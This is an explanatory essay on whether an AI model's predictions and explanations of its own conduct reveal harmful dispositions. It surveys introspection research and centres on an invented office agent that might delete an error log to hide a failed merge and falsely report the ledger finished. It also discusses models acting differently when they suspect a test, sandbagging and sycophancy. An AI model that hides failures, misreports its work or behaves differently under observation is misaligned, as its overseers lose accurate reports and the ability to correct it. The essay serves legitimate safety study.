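# Self-prediction and self-explanation by AI models as evidence about harmful dispositions

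## What a model's statement about its own conduct could show

An AI language model can predict what it would do in a described situation (self-prediction) or explain, after acting, why it did what it did (self-explanation). Developers and safety researchers collect both kinds of statement, hoping to learn whether a model tends to lie, cheat or sabotage its work, but they disagree about how much either is worth as evidence. Their arguments draw on experiments with language models and on older philosophical work about what people can know of their own actions.

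In an invented example, a firm has an office agent merge the month's invoices into a ledger overnight. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that perform actions, observe the effects and adapt to the feedback. The firm's agent consists of a language model and a harness, the program that calls the model, builds its prompts and runs its tools. The merge fails halfway, and the accounting software writes an error log that the office manager would read in the morning. The agent has permission to delete files because clearing out temporary files is part of its job. It could report the failure, or it could delete the log and report that the ledger is finished.

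The developer can ask the model in advance, "If a task failed and left an error log, would you delete the log to hide the failure?" Or the developer can wait until a monitoring system marks a deletion as possibly harmful (a flagged action) and then ask, "Why did you delete the error log?" The developer can check whether the log is gone without asking the model, so the answers matter for what they could suggest about the model's behavior at other times and in other workplaces.

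### Acts, capabilities and dispositions

A disposition is a model's tendency to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation, and it can be measured as a rate over repeated trials. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* opens with philosophers' standard example, a vase that is fragile even if it never shatters. Philosophers usually describe a disposition by its stimulus conditions and its characteristic manifestation. For the office agent, the stimulus conditions are a failed task, a log that reveals the failure, and permission to delete, and the manifestation is deleting the log.

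Language models generally choose their words with an element of chance, so the same night replayed a hundred times may end in several ways, and a model's conduct has to be measured as a rate. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) do this in *Strangers to Themselves*. They divide each behavioural test into conditions and measure a rate for each one, such as how often a model gives up a correct answer under pushback when the question comes from a particular school subject. The rate depends on the condition as well as the model. For example, an agent might delete logs on 5% of nights when the manager has demanded a finished ledger and on almost none when she hasn't.

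A single deletion therefore proves only that the rate is above zero. The model might do this rarely or often.

Capability is a different matter again. Any agent that can clear temporary files can delete a log, so a test of skill will not tell the discreet agent from the honest one. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference into mathematics. (Their word for a disposition is "propensity".) The standard model of a capability makes the chance of success

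$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b))$$

where $\theta$ is the subject's ability, $b$ the difficulty of the task, $a$ the steepness of the curve and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which climbs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For a propensity they multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling:

$$P = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta))$$

Here $\theta$ is the strength of the tendency, $b_l$ and $b_u$ are the edges of the band in which the task goes well, and $A$ scales the peak to 1. Readiness to delete files fits the second shape, because an agent with too little never clears the disk and one with too much erases records that people need.

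Their estimates from one set of tasks predicted behaviour on tasks held back from the estimation, and propensity and capability together predicted better than either alone. This is decent evidence that tendencies are more stable than a collection of single acts. But the tendencies were mild (a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, a readiness to make claims without the knowledge to support them), and the experimenters had pushed the models towards them. The results don't show whether an unprompted tendency to hide failures would be equally stable from one office to another.

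Finetuning is the further training of a finished model on a chosen set of examples. It can change how often the agent deletes logs and how the model talks about deleting them, but a change in one doesn't guarantee a matching change in the other. A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. The agent's chain of thought that night might contain a line about what the manager will see. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves.

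### Why ask a model that one could run

The most direct way to learn the office agent's deletion rate is to stage the failed merge many times and count the deletions. Where that is easy, there seems little reason to ask the model instead. But behavioural tests cover only a small part of the settings in which a model works. Blandfort and Pawar point out that the gap is widest for long tasks with tools and several parties, which are expensive to build and difficult to measure faithfully. Other situations are dangerous to stage with real systems.

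Rare behaviour is hard to catch by testing. If the agent deletes the log after one in a thousand failed tasks, a tester needs about 3,000 staged failures for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A firm with a million failed tasks a year would lose about a thousand logs.

The agent may also recognise that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for evaluation awareness, notes that a model may then behave well because someone is testing it, or badly because it has worked out that nothing in a simulation has consequences. The evidence on the size of the effect is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests ranging from chat to robot control, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39% of the others. This is a correlation, and the same paper finds no systematic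 influence on outcomes. In one episode, a model reasoned that the test's right answer might be refusal, then carried out the pour that its operator had ordered. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites stronger evidence from an intervention by Anthropic. Researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, away from voicing such suspicions, and in some cases it then took more misaligned actions in scenarios built to tempt it. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that when reasoning models state that they are under test, their behaviour hardly changes.

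Asking a model what it would do takes seconds and puts no real records at risk. However, the model may still recognize that it is being tested, because a question like "Would you delete the log to hide the failure?" is at least as obviously a test as a staged failure is.

### Forecast, intention and judgement

Suppose a developer asks a model whether it would delete a log in a given situation, and the model answers, "I would not do that." The answer could be a prediction that the model will leave the log alone in such situations. It could also express an intention to do so, or a judgement that deleting the log would be wrong. The developer wants a prediction but may well be getting an intention or a judgement.

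In *Intention*, the philosopher Anscombe (1957) observed that grammar does not distinguish a prediction from an expression of intention. "I am going to fail this exam", an example in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, is a gloomy prediction from one student and a plan from another. Anscombe distinguished the two by how the speaker would justify them. A prediction is justified by evidence, and an intention by reasons for acting. They also go wrong differently. Anscombe imagines a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the detective has recorded something wrongly, but if the shopper's own list doesn't match, the mistake may lie in what he did. Similarly, an agent that answered "no" and later deleted the log did not necessarily lie, because it may have expressed an intention that was never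 carried out.

A person can also intend to do something without expecting to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) discusses someone who intends to post the bills on the way to work but, knowing how forgetful he is, doesn't believe he will. Some philosophers reply that he intends only to try. Anscombe allowed that "I am not going to" as an intention and "I am going to" as a belief might even occur together, and a model could coherently give both answers about the log.

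In *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, White uses an example to distinguish predicting what one will do from judging what would be best. A friend who has come into money says he will probably gamble it away. He agrees that saving it would be better, but says he is merely predicting, and that anyone who knows him would predict the same. White finds something wrong with this attitude, because the friend speculates about his own conduct when it is his to decide. For a developer, though, a prediction like the friend's is more useful than a judgement about what would be best, because the developer wants to know what the model is likely to do.

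Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that deliberation crowds out prediction, which raises doubt about whether anyone can sensibly give such an answer about a choice that is still open. In White's version of the argument, you lie in bed deciding whether to get up, and you judge that you will probably stay there. If you count this as a reason to get up, and it persuades you, the probability drops and you no longer have that reason. So the probability of a choice can't be a consideration in making it. Levi went further and held that no one can assign such probabilities at all while deliberating, which Alan Hájek disputes in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016).

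The office agent's developer does not need to settle that dispute because, as White says, the argument covers only the decision an agent is making now. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, illustrate the difference with a guest house whose owner asks each morning whether you will have toast today and whether you expect to order it tomorrow. Your answer about today is an order, which she can charge you for, but your answer about tomorrow can only report an inclination or an expectation. A model answering questions in a test chat is not facing a failed merge, so its answer to the question about the log can also only report an inclination or an expectation.

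Berislav Marušić objects more broadly that it is "epistemic evasion" to settle from evidence what one will do when the decision is one's own. White replies that a person can see that a resolution made now wouldn't hold when the time comes, and still accept full responsibility for what he does then. White seems right. In any case, the objection concerns the speaker's integrity, and a forecast made this way can still be accurate.

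When a model answers a question about its conduct by deciding what it would do, the way it reaches that answer affects the answer's value as evidence. Liu and Price draw on the philosopher Richard Moran's observation that a person who asks "What am I going to do now?" normally considers the reasons for and against, and knows what they will do because they have decided it. A model that handles the developer's question in this way will think about the manager, the ledger and honesty, and conclude that it would leave the log alone. A person's memory and planning then carry the decision forward. Van Duijn and colleagues call language models memory-less functions, and unless the harness stores the exchange, a decision made in Monday's test chat will not carry over to Thursday night. The model itself does persist, and it may weigh the same reasons in the same way when the time comes. That supports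 an inference from its answer to its later conduct, but the inference assumes that the agent, in the middle of a broken merge, stops to consider the log at all.

A developer can push the model towards a forecast by asking on how many of a hundred such nights the log would be gone by morning, since intentions aren't expressed as percentages. Blandfort and Pawar use this kind of numerical question, among others, in their experiments.

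### From a forecast to a disposition

Even a clear forecast does not by itself establish a model's disposition. The developer needs five premises to conclude from the model's "no" that the office agent rarely deletes logs.

1. The model has a stable tendency in situations of this kind.
2. The model has information about that tendency.
3. Its answer draws on that information.
4. The answer is sincere.
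5. The situation described in the question matches the one the agent will meet.

Stability can fail for innocent reasons. If deletion depends on the folder's name or a stray phrase in the harness's instructions, the model has no single deletion rate to report, although there may be rates for specific folder names or instructions.

A model's statement about its own conduct could draw on several sources of information. The model may have read about how AI agents behave, and may forecast its own conduct from that reading much as a well-read outsider would. Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, call this "extrospection" and contrast it with evidence from the model's internal states. Such a forecast can be right, but the developer could have got it from another model or a colleague, unless the model also has privileged access, meaning information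 about itself that an outsider with the same behavioural record lacks.

A model may have information about its own conduct and still not use it when describing itself. Perez and Long judged the self-reports of 2023 models spurious because they reflected, among other influences, imitation of human writing and the rewards of training on human feedback. They were discussing reports of pain and desire, but the worry easily extends to reports of conduct. People often write that they would never hide a mistake, and raters presumably like to hear it, so a model could learn to say this regardless of its own deletion rate.

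For the dispositions that matter most, the weakest part of the argument seems to be its assumption that the model answers sincerely. An agent that deletes logs to appear reliable has the same motive to answer "no" when asked about it. The tendency under investigation would then distort the answer. Being bad with spreadsheets does not distort what a model says about spreadsheets in this way. An admission seems harder to explain away, though a model might also make one because the question's wording invited it.

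Even an honest, well-informed answer to the developer's question may be about a different case from the one the agent faces. The developer names both the deletion and its purpose when asking the question. On the night itself, no one mentions hiding anything. The agent has a folder full of files, an instruction to leave things tidy and a task that won't finish. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues make a related criticism of personality tests built on "what would you do" questions, which elicit a tendency outside any real or consequential situation.

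### From an explanation to a disposition

A self-explanation is easier to assess than a self-prediction in one respect, because it concerns a deletion that has happened, not an imagined one. Suppose the model says it removed the log because its instructions told it to leave the workspace clean. The developer needs four premises to infer from this answer how the agent will behave in future.

1. The deletion had causes that one can identify.
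2. The model has information about them.
3. Its account reports them sincerely.
4. Those causes will operate again.

Anscombe defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies, and she noted that a person can refuse the question by saying "I did not know I was doing that." If the agent mistook the log for a temporary file, "Why did you hide the failure?" has no answer, and the fault looks more like incompetence than dishonesty. Her example of the man at the pump is harder, because he knows that the water he is pumping will poison the household but says that he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. An agent that knew what the log contained and says it was only tidying up is in much the same position. Anscombe went on to ask whether a person can determine what their intentions are just by saying what they are.

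The deletion may also have had too many causes to name. Dozens of features of the prompt and of past training might each have made it slightly more likely, and a one-sentence reason would then oversimplify.

It is doubtful that the model knows what caused the deletion, because it answers the question in a fresh call, with that night's transcript as part of its input. This situation has no close human counterpart. A colleague who read the same transcript could write an equally fluent account. If the chain of thought from that night survives, both can quote it, but if it omits what drove the deletion, both may miss it. The model's account can therefore be a confabulation, which is plausible and not meant to deceive but doesn't name the real causes. It can also be a lie, told from the same motive as a false forecast.

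What the deletion implies about the model's future conduct depends on what caused it. If the instruction about a clean workspace caused it, the firm can reword the instruction, and the old deletion rate would then no longer be a guide to the new one. If the cause was instead training that rewarded the model for reporting finished work, the same pressure would be present in every office that uses the model, including those whose instructions never mention tidiness.

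## Whether a model predicts itself better than an outsider can

The office agent's forecast of its own deletions is better evidence than another model's forecast of them only if the agent has privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger as an example of privileged access. A person feels their own hunger directly, but everyone else has to infer it.

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into an experiment. It defines a model M1 as knowing a fact about itself by introspection if M1 reports the fact correctly and a stronger model M2, given M1's training data and asked the same question, does not. This excludes many true things that chatbots say about themselves. GPT-4o is right when it says "I am GPT-4o", but it probably learned that from its training data or its prompt. A model that correctly says it is bad at three-digit multiplication may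 have been trained on data in which many of its answers were marked wrong, and another model could draw the same conclusion from that data.

The experimenters didn't give M2 all of M1's training data. They trained it on a large sample of M1's behaviour, assuming that this was roughly as good for the purpose. M2's forecast of M1 is a cross-prediction. If $a(M, T)$ is the accuracy with which model $M$ forecasts the behaviour of model $T$ after training on examples of it, the test for privileged access is whether

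$$a(M_1, M_1) > a(M_2, M_1)$$

### How the test works

In one question from the experiment, researchers ask a model what the second character of its response would be if it had to complete the sentence "Near the summits of Mount". They then give the model only the unfinished sentence in a separate conversation. If it writes "Fuji", the correct prediction was "u".

The questions ask for a property of the response, such as its second character, whether the next number in a series would be even, or whether the model would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. If asked for the response itself, a model could ignore the word "suppose" and complete the sentence, and it would be right every time without predicting anything. The experimenters also allowed no chain of thought, in which a model could have drafted its response and read off the second character.

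A model can score well on self-prediction questions by always giving the most common answer. If it continues number series with an even number 80% of the time, for example, it could score 80% by always predicting "even". Binder and colleagues therefore compared every score with the score from this strategy. Before any special training, the models did about as well as that baseline, and GPT-4o's accuracy was 32.6%.

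The experimenters then finetuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on kinds of prompt absent from that training. The properties it had to predict stayed the same, so a model might practise naming the second character of its Wikipedia completions and then face the same question about lists of animals. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 49.4%. The experimenters created the outsiders by finetuning other models on the same number and mix of examples of M1's behaviour.

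### What the 2024 models could forecast

Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, after training on Llama's behaviour, predicted it correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was the more capable model, so its lower score is unlikely to reflect a lack of skill. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour better than Llama did, by 49.4% to 36.6%. GPT-4 had an advantage in predicting itself too, but GPT-3.5's advantage was only 0.8 percentage points.

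Binder and colleagues checked several other explanations for why Llama predicted its own behaviour better than GPT-4o did. More examples of Llama's behaviour would probably not have helped GPT-4o, whose accuracy levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000. If Llama had only learned a simple rule about itself, such as that it repeats the last item in a list, a capable outsider should have learned it too. Finetuning might also have made the models' behaviour less varied and so easier to predict. To control for this, they resampled the prompts so that behaviour was about equally varied before and after training, and the results held.

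A disposition is a rate, so a developer would want to know whether a model can forecast how often it does something, not only what it does most often. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. When asked to forecast the second character of its answer, it should say "a" 70% of the time. The finetuning examples included only the model's top answer to each prompt, not how often it gave each answer. Even so, on lists of animals, self-prediction training cut Llama's average gap between forecast and actual frequencies from 23.0 to 8.7, while cross-prediction training cut it only to 21.3. GPT-4o showed similar gains across several properties, and Llama's gains elsewhere were smaller.

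Binder and colleagues also tested whether a model's forecasts still match its behaviour after that behaviour changes. They took the GPT-4o that they had already trained to forecast itself and finetuned it again on 1,000 ordinary responses written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about hypothetical behaviour. The finetuning also changed how GPT-4o responded to other prompts. On those prompts, its forecasts matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If the forecasts had relied on facts about itself memorised in the earlier training, they should have stayed closer to the old behaviour. GPT-4 gave similar results and GPT-3.5 weaker ones.

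These results all come from models that newer ones have since replaced, and at best the forecasts were still wrong about half the time. A developer who questioned one of these models without finetuning it first would have got little more than a guess at the most common answer. The models may have had information about their own behaviour all along, but their answers drew on it only after finetuning.

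### Self-simulation and its limits

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models worked by self-simulation. A model asked for the second character of its response would first compute the response internally, as if about to write it, and then pick out the character. For the sentence about the mountain, some layer of the network would arrive at "Fuji" and a later layer would extract the "u". Forecast frequencies matched the actual ones well, which suggests that the model may simulate a range of possible responses and not just the most likely one. This mechanism is a conjecture, since the experiments tested only behaviour.

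The conjecture does explain where the models failed. A language model writes its text piece by piece, and each piece takes a full pass through the network. The model might be able to work out a one-word response within the pass that begins its answer to the developer. It could not do the same for a film review, because each of the review's hundreds of words depends on the ones before, and the model would have to work through them all before reporting whether the review was favourable. The models did no better than the baseline at predicting the sentiment of a review they would write, the name of the main character in a story, or the length of their own response. GPT-4o had trouble predicting even the third word of its output.

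The ledger merge is much longer than a film review. It involves many calls to the model, with results from the accounting software in between, and no single pass could simulate the whole process. The developer could shorten the task by showing the model a transcript that stops just before the deletion and asking what it would do next. But at that point it is about as easy to let the model continue and observe what it does. Binder and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their own tasks have no practical application, because anyone who wants to know the answer can run the model.

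Their most safety-relevant test gave the model no advantage. The model had to predict whether it would change its answer to a question when the user replied "Are you sure?", a form of sycophancy. Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%, where guessing would give 50%. The behaviour was fairly predictable, but a developer with a record of it could have done just as well by asking GPT-4o. One possible reason is that the model would have to simulate its first answer and then its reaction to the challenge. Models may also change their answers for reasons that are easy to see from outside, such as the difficulty of the question.

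The training also did not carry over to most other kinds of self-knowledge. On a benchmark of situational awareness, the finetuned models improved at the task of predicting their own next tokens (the pieces in which a model writes text), but not consistently at the other tasks. They showed no clear gains in coordinating with copies of themselves or in sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

### Privileged access or mere similarity

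GPT-4o may have predicted Llama badly because the two models differ so much in training data and knowledge. A model more like Llama might have predicted Llama as well as Llama did. If so, Llama's advantage would come from similarity, and it would have no information about itself that a similar model lacks. Binder and colleagues trained each model to predict the other, and the results show that neither is simply the better predictor. But they don't rule out similarity as the explanation, because the two models are equally different whichever one is predicting.

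Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raised this objection and designed a test around it. They took 21 open models, including some that differ only in the random numbers from which training started. Such near twins make much stricter outsiders than GPT-4o. The subject was grammar, where an experimenter can look up what a model "knows" without asking it. Given a grammatical sentence $S_1$ and an almost identical ungrammatical one $S_2$, the model's preference is the difference in the log probabilities it assigns to them:

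$$\Delta\text{Direct} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

The experimenters also asked each model directly, for example, which of two sentences was better English, and computed a second score, $\Delta\text{Meta}$, from the probabilities of its possible replies. If models have privileged access, model A's stated preferences should follow A's own probabilities more closely than they follow those of a very similar model.

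Over 294 sentence pairs on which the models disagreed enough to be informative, a model's statements correlated with its own probabilities no better than with those of its twins or of other models in its family. The correlation was significantly lower only with unrelated models, by 0.03. The correlation between a model's statements and its own probabilities never rose above 0.25. The models mostly judged the grammar correctly when asked, so they had understood the questions. Song and colleagues repeated the comparison with a choice between two ways to continue a text, using Wikipedia, news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words, and again found that models had no advantage in predicting themselves.

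The two sets of results conflict less than their titles suggest, because Song and colleagues did no finetuning, and Binder and colleagues also found little self-knowledge before finetuning. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that larger, closed models might behave differently. The remaining dispute is whether finetuning brought out privileged access or something that a nearly identical model would share. Binder's experiment on changed behaviour provides some evidence of privileged access, because GPT-4o before and after the second finetuning are closely related models, and the later model's predictions matched its own behaviour better than the earlier model's. But Binder and colleagues call this evidence indirect, since it assumes that another model trained on the same 1,000 responses would not have changed in the same way. A stronger test would train a model nearly identical to Llama on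 Llama's behaviour and check whether it still predicted that behaviour less accurately than Llama did (48.5%).

Learned ideas about oneself are another possible source of accurate forecasts. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that a model may correctly describe itself as a transformer-based language model because its developers trained it to, without ever inspecting its own architecture. For Lindsey, a self-description counts as introspective only if it would have been different had the internal state been different. Most earlier work on self-prediction, Lindsey adds, did not examine models' internal activations, so it left open how their claims relate to what happens inside them. (Lindsey's own experiments alter the activations and see whether the model notices.)

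The objection has some force against the questions about wealth-seeking. Llama might have picked up a general idea of itself as a prudent assistant and used it to answer. M2 was given Llama's behaviour but not the training that would have supplied this idea, so comparing the two models cannot rule this out. The objection is much weaker against the questions about the second character of Llama's response, because a general idea of its own personality would not help Llama predict which animal it would name next.

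### Disagreement over what counts as introspection

Some of the dispute is about what "introspection" means. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that self-simulation would give a model privileged access, but they argue that introspection in the strong sense also requires the model to represent its internal state as its own. Every computation in a language model uses its hidden states, they argue, and nobody thinks that a model introspects when it classifies a film review as positive. A model can simulate "Fuji" and report its second letter, "u", without necessarily representing the word as its own likely response.

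Whether a model represents anything about itself matters less to a developer than to a philosopher. If the model forecast its deletions by simulating itself, the forecast would still contain information that an outsider lacked.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a much less demanding definition of introspection. They note that many philosophers and psychologists doubt that even people have special access to their own minds. On this view, people understand themselves with the same methods they use to understand others, for instance by explaining their recent behavior or simulating what they are likely to do. They therefore call a model's self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause the report.

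Comșa and Shanahan apply this to two reports by Google's Gemini models. In the first, a model wrote a short poem about elephants and then described its creative process, which it said included reading the poem aloud several times. It could not do this, and they conclude that it was imitating the way human writers talk. In the second, a model wrote a sentence and then judged whether its temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words, was high or low. The model had no direct access to the setting, but a high temperature made the sentence strange, and the model inferred the temperature from that. Comșa and Shanahan accept this as minimal introspection because the temperature caused the sentence and the sentence caused the report.

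In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) reply with the case of a sleeping patient. An experimenter takes the patient's temperature, wakes him and shows him the thermometer, and the patient correctly says that he has a fever. His fever caused the reading and the reading caused his report, but he hasn't introspected, since anyone in the room could have read the thermometer. On their definition, introspection must yield information about internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

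They also reran the temperature task on four models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families, varying the subject and tone of the sentence. The models nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a "factual" sentence, whatever the true setting. In a second experiment, models judged the temperature of their own sentences no better than a different model did, and neither beat chance. These results undermine the claim that the models could report their temperature reliably. They are weak evidence about self-knowledge in general, though, because temperature acts only at the last step, when the network's scores are turned into a choice of word. A model that can't report its temperature could still report a good deal about its tendencies.

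The definition that mentions an outsider is more useful to a developer. An agent that rereads last night's transcript and correctly infers that it tends to hide failures would satisfy Comșa and Shanahan's definition if that tendency had produced the transcript, but a colleague could tell the developer the same thing after reading the same transcript. However, self-simulation seems not to meet the outsider definition's condition about computation. If Llama finds the second character of its response by simulating the response, a third party can run Llama on the prompt with about the same amount of computation and read the character. Song, Lederman and colleagues nevertheless cite Binder's result as evidence of privileged self-access in finetuned models. A model that could forecast the outcome of a whole night's work in one short answer would clearly fit their definition, but the 2024 models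 failed at that kind of forecast. Comșa and Shanahan likewise describe Binder's effect as small and confined to short tasks.

### Forecasts without special training

Developers mostly question models that nobody has finetuned to forecast themselves. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested 11 such models, among them Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Llama 3.3 70B, on 796 items. The models had to answer without a chain of thought. There were four tasks:

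- forecasting a particular word near the start of the model's own answer, where scores ran from 38.2% to 60.4%
- forecasting which of two actions the model would favour in an ethical dilemma after reasoning it through, from 54.1% to 70.3%
- recognising which of several paraphrased prompts had led the model to write a given text, from 36.3% to 60.7%
- guessing a secret word from clues that another copy of the model had written, from 91.0% to 99.2%

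Models that did well on one task did not reliably do well on another. Grok had the best average mainly because it was good at recognising prompts, while Llama led on the two forecasting tasks. A model's good record on one sort of question about itself therefore gives the developer little evidence of how well it will answer another sort.

Naphade and colleagues then had the models answer the same questions about one another. Models were generally better at estimating their own behaviour than other models were (p = 0.021). They take this as evidence of privileged access without finetuning, which would go beyond what Binder and colleagues found. But unlike Binder's outsiders, theirs had not been trained on the behaviour of the model they were forecasting. A model that beats an untrained outsider may know only what a record of its behaviour would have shown. The comparison also has no control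 for similarity. A further weakness is that, in the word-forecasting task, a model asked for the first word of its answer can get it right by starting to answer. Binder and colleagues prevented this by asking about properties of the answer.

The dilemmas are more interesting because the choice to be predicted comes after long reasoning. Naphade and colleagues generated 750 of them by combining moral conflicts, such as loyalty against truth, with different relationships, settings and complications. They kept the 196 on which a panel of three models, two of them among the 11 under test, disagreed strongly. For each dilemma they collected three probability distributions over the two actions. They obtained $p$ by letting the model reason step by step ten times and averaging its conclusions, and $p^*$ by asking for its immediate answer. For the forecast, $p'$, they told the model to predict what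 its future self would conclude after careful reasoning, and not to solve the dilemma.

They then compared two distances, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p') \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*)$$

For GPT 5.2, the forecast was much closer to the reasoned conclusion than the immediate answer was. Naphade and colleagues say that this "definitively shows" that models have access to their long-term behaviour before carrying it out.

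A model told to imagine the outcome of careful thought may just give the dilemma more careful thought. Its answer would then move towards the reasoned one without any self-knowledge, so that movement does not by itself show that the model knows itself. Naphade and colleagues' analysis of the internal workings of a different model, Qwen3-32B, fits this explanation. When that model made a forecast, its attention (the weight it gives to each earlier part of the text) was spread more widely over the dilemma than when it answered at once. Copying the wider pattern into the immediate answer reproduced 23.9% of the difference between the immediate answer and the forecast. Naphade and colleagues conjecture that the wider spread leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma, much as a chain of thought would.

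The office agent's decision to keep or delete an error log is also a choice between two actions after a long lead-up, so its developer would find a forecast of this kind far more useful than a prediction of the second letter of a word. Testing whether it would be more useful than an outsider's forecast would require a comparison like Binder's, in which another model trains on GPT 5.2's past decisions and then forecasts the same dilemmas.

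## Whether models can detect their own internal states

A model can predict its own behaviour correctly without detecting any of its internal states. If the office agent correctly predicts that it would leave the error log alone, it may only be repeating what has been written about honest assistants. Introspection in the strict sense means that an internal state causes the model's report of it, rather than the model inferring the state from general knowledge or its own output.

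A forecast is also made too early to be a report of this kind. Whatever state leads the agent to delete a log arises during the failed merge, and it may not exist yet when the developer asks about it in a test chat. The model might produce a similar state by simulating its response, as Binder and colleagues suggested. But *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* points out that a model can also answer questions about itself correctly in ways that look quite unlike introspection.

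Lindsey sets four conditions for a model's report about its internal state to count as introspective. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes. The state must influence the report inside the network, not through the model reading its own earlier replies. Finally, the model must detect the state before describing it. To illustrate this last condition, Lindsey imagines stimulating neurons that make a model output "love", then asking the model what it is thinking about. It may answer "I am thinking about love" only because the stimulation made "love" the most likely word to complete the sentence, and not because it had detected the state beforehand. Lindsey's experiments offer only indirect evidence on this condition.

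### How concept injection works

To check whether a report depends on an internal state, an experimenter has to know what the state is, so Lindsey creates one using a method called concept injection. As a language model processes text, each layer of the network computes long lists of numbers called activations, and particular patterns in them correspond to particular concepts. Concept injection adds one of these patterns while the model is doing something else.

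1. Find the pattern for a concept such as bread. The experimenter gives the model the request "Tell me about bread", records the activations just before the reply, and subtracts the average activations for the same request about other words. The difference is a vector, $v_c$.
2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on half of the trials. Then add the vector to the activations $h_\ell$ at one layer, with a chosen strength $\alpha$:

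$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v_c$$

3. Ask the model whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
4. Run the same conversation without the injection and compare the answers.

The prompt is identical with and without the injection, so the model can't use it to tell which kind of trial it is in. However, an injection might make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey therefore injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and found no increase in "yes" answers. The model might also say "bread" because of the injection and then infer from its own words that something was wrong. To rule this out, Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model claimed to detect a thought before naming it, named it correctly and wrote coherently.

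### What Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed

Lindsey tested nine of Anthropic's Claude models from 2025 and earlier on 50 concepts. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding on about 20% of trials with the injection at its most effective strength and about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models falsely claimed to detect one.

Even at the best settings, the two models failed about four times in five. Sometimes a model denied noticing anything while the concept appeared in its reply, as in "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When the injection was too strong, the concept dominated the reply, and a model injected with "dust" reported a faint speck of it. Models also described injected thoughts as "overly intense" or as standing out unnaturally, but the experiment could not confirm those details.

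Success also depended on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it answered "yes" 42% of the time with injections and 20% without, but just two of 50 replies suggested it had recognised the injected concept. A developer asking the office agent about its conduct usually doesn't know which internal state to mention.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to questioning an agent about a flagged action. The experimenter inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's side of the conversation and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident. If the experimenter also injected the word's concept into the model's activations before the word appeared, the model tended to accept the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier internal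 states as well as the text.

This result is encouraging for self-explanation because the office agent answers questions about last night in a fresh call. When the same model rereads exactly the same transcript, it computes much the same activations, so information about what preceded the deletion may still be available to it. But the experiment also shows that such a report can be wrong, because an artificial state made the model claim it had chosen a word that it had not chosen.

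### Noticing without identifying

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Qwen flagged up to 53.9% of injections, depending on the layer, and Llama up to 31.7%. Neither reported an injection when there was none, in 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. (With so few trials, the true false-alarm rates could still be as high as about 10% and 6%.)

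The models were much worse at naming the injected concept than at noticing the injection. Qwen named it in at most 13.9% of trials and Llama in at most 12.9%. These are the rates to compare with Opus's 20%, because Lindsey required the model to both notice the injection and name the concept. Lederman and Mahowald's rates all exclude incoherent replies, which strong injections often cause. Qwen noticed injections best at layer 30 but named the concepts best at layer 70.

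Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models notice an injected concept and identify it through separate processes. On their account, a model detects that something is unusual but not what it is, and names the right concept only because the injection makes the model more likely to talk about that concept.

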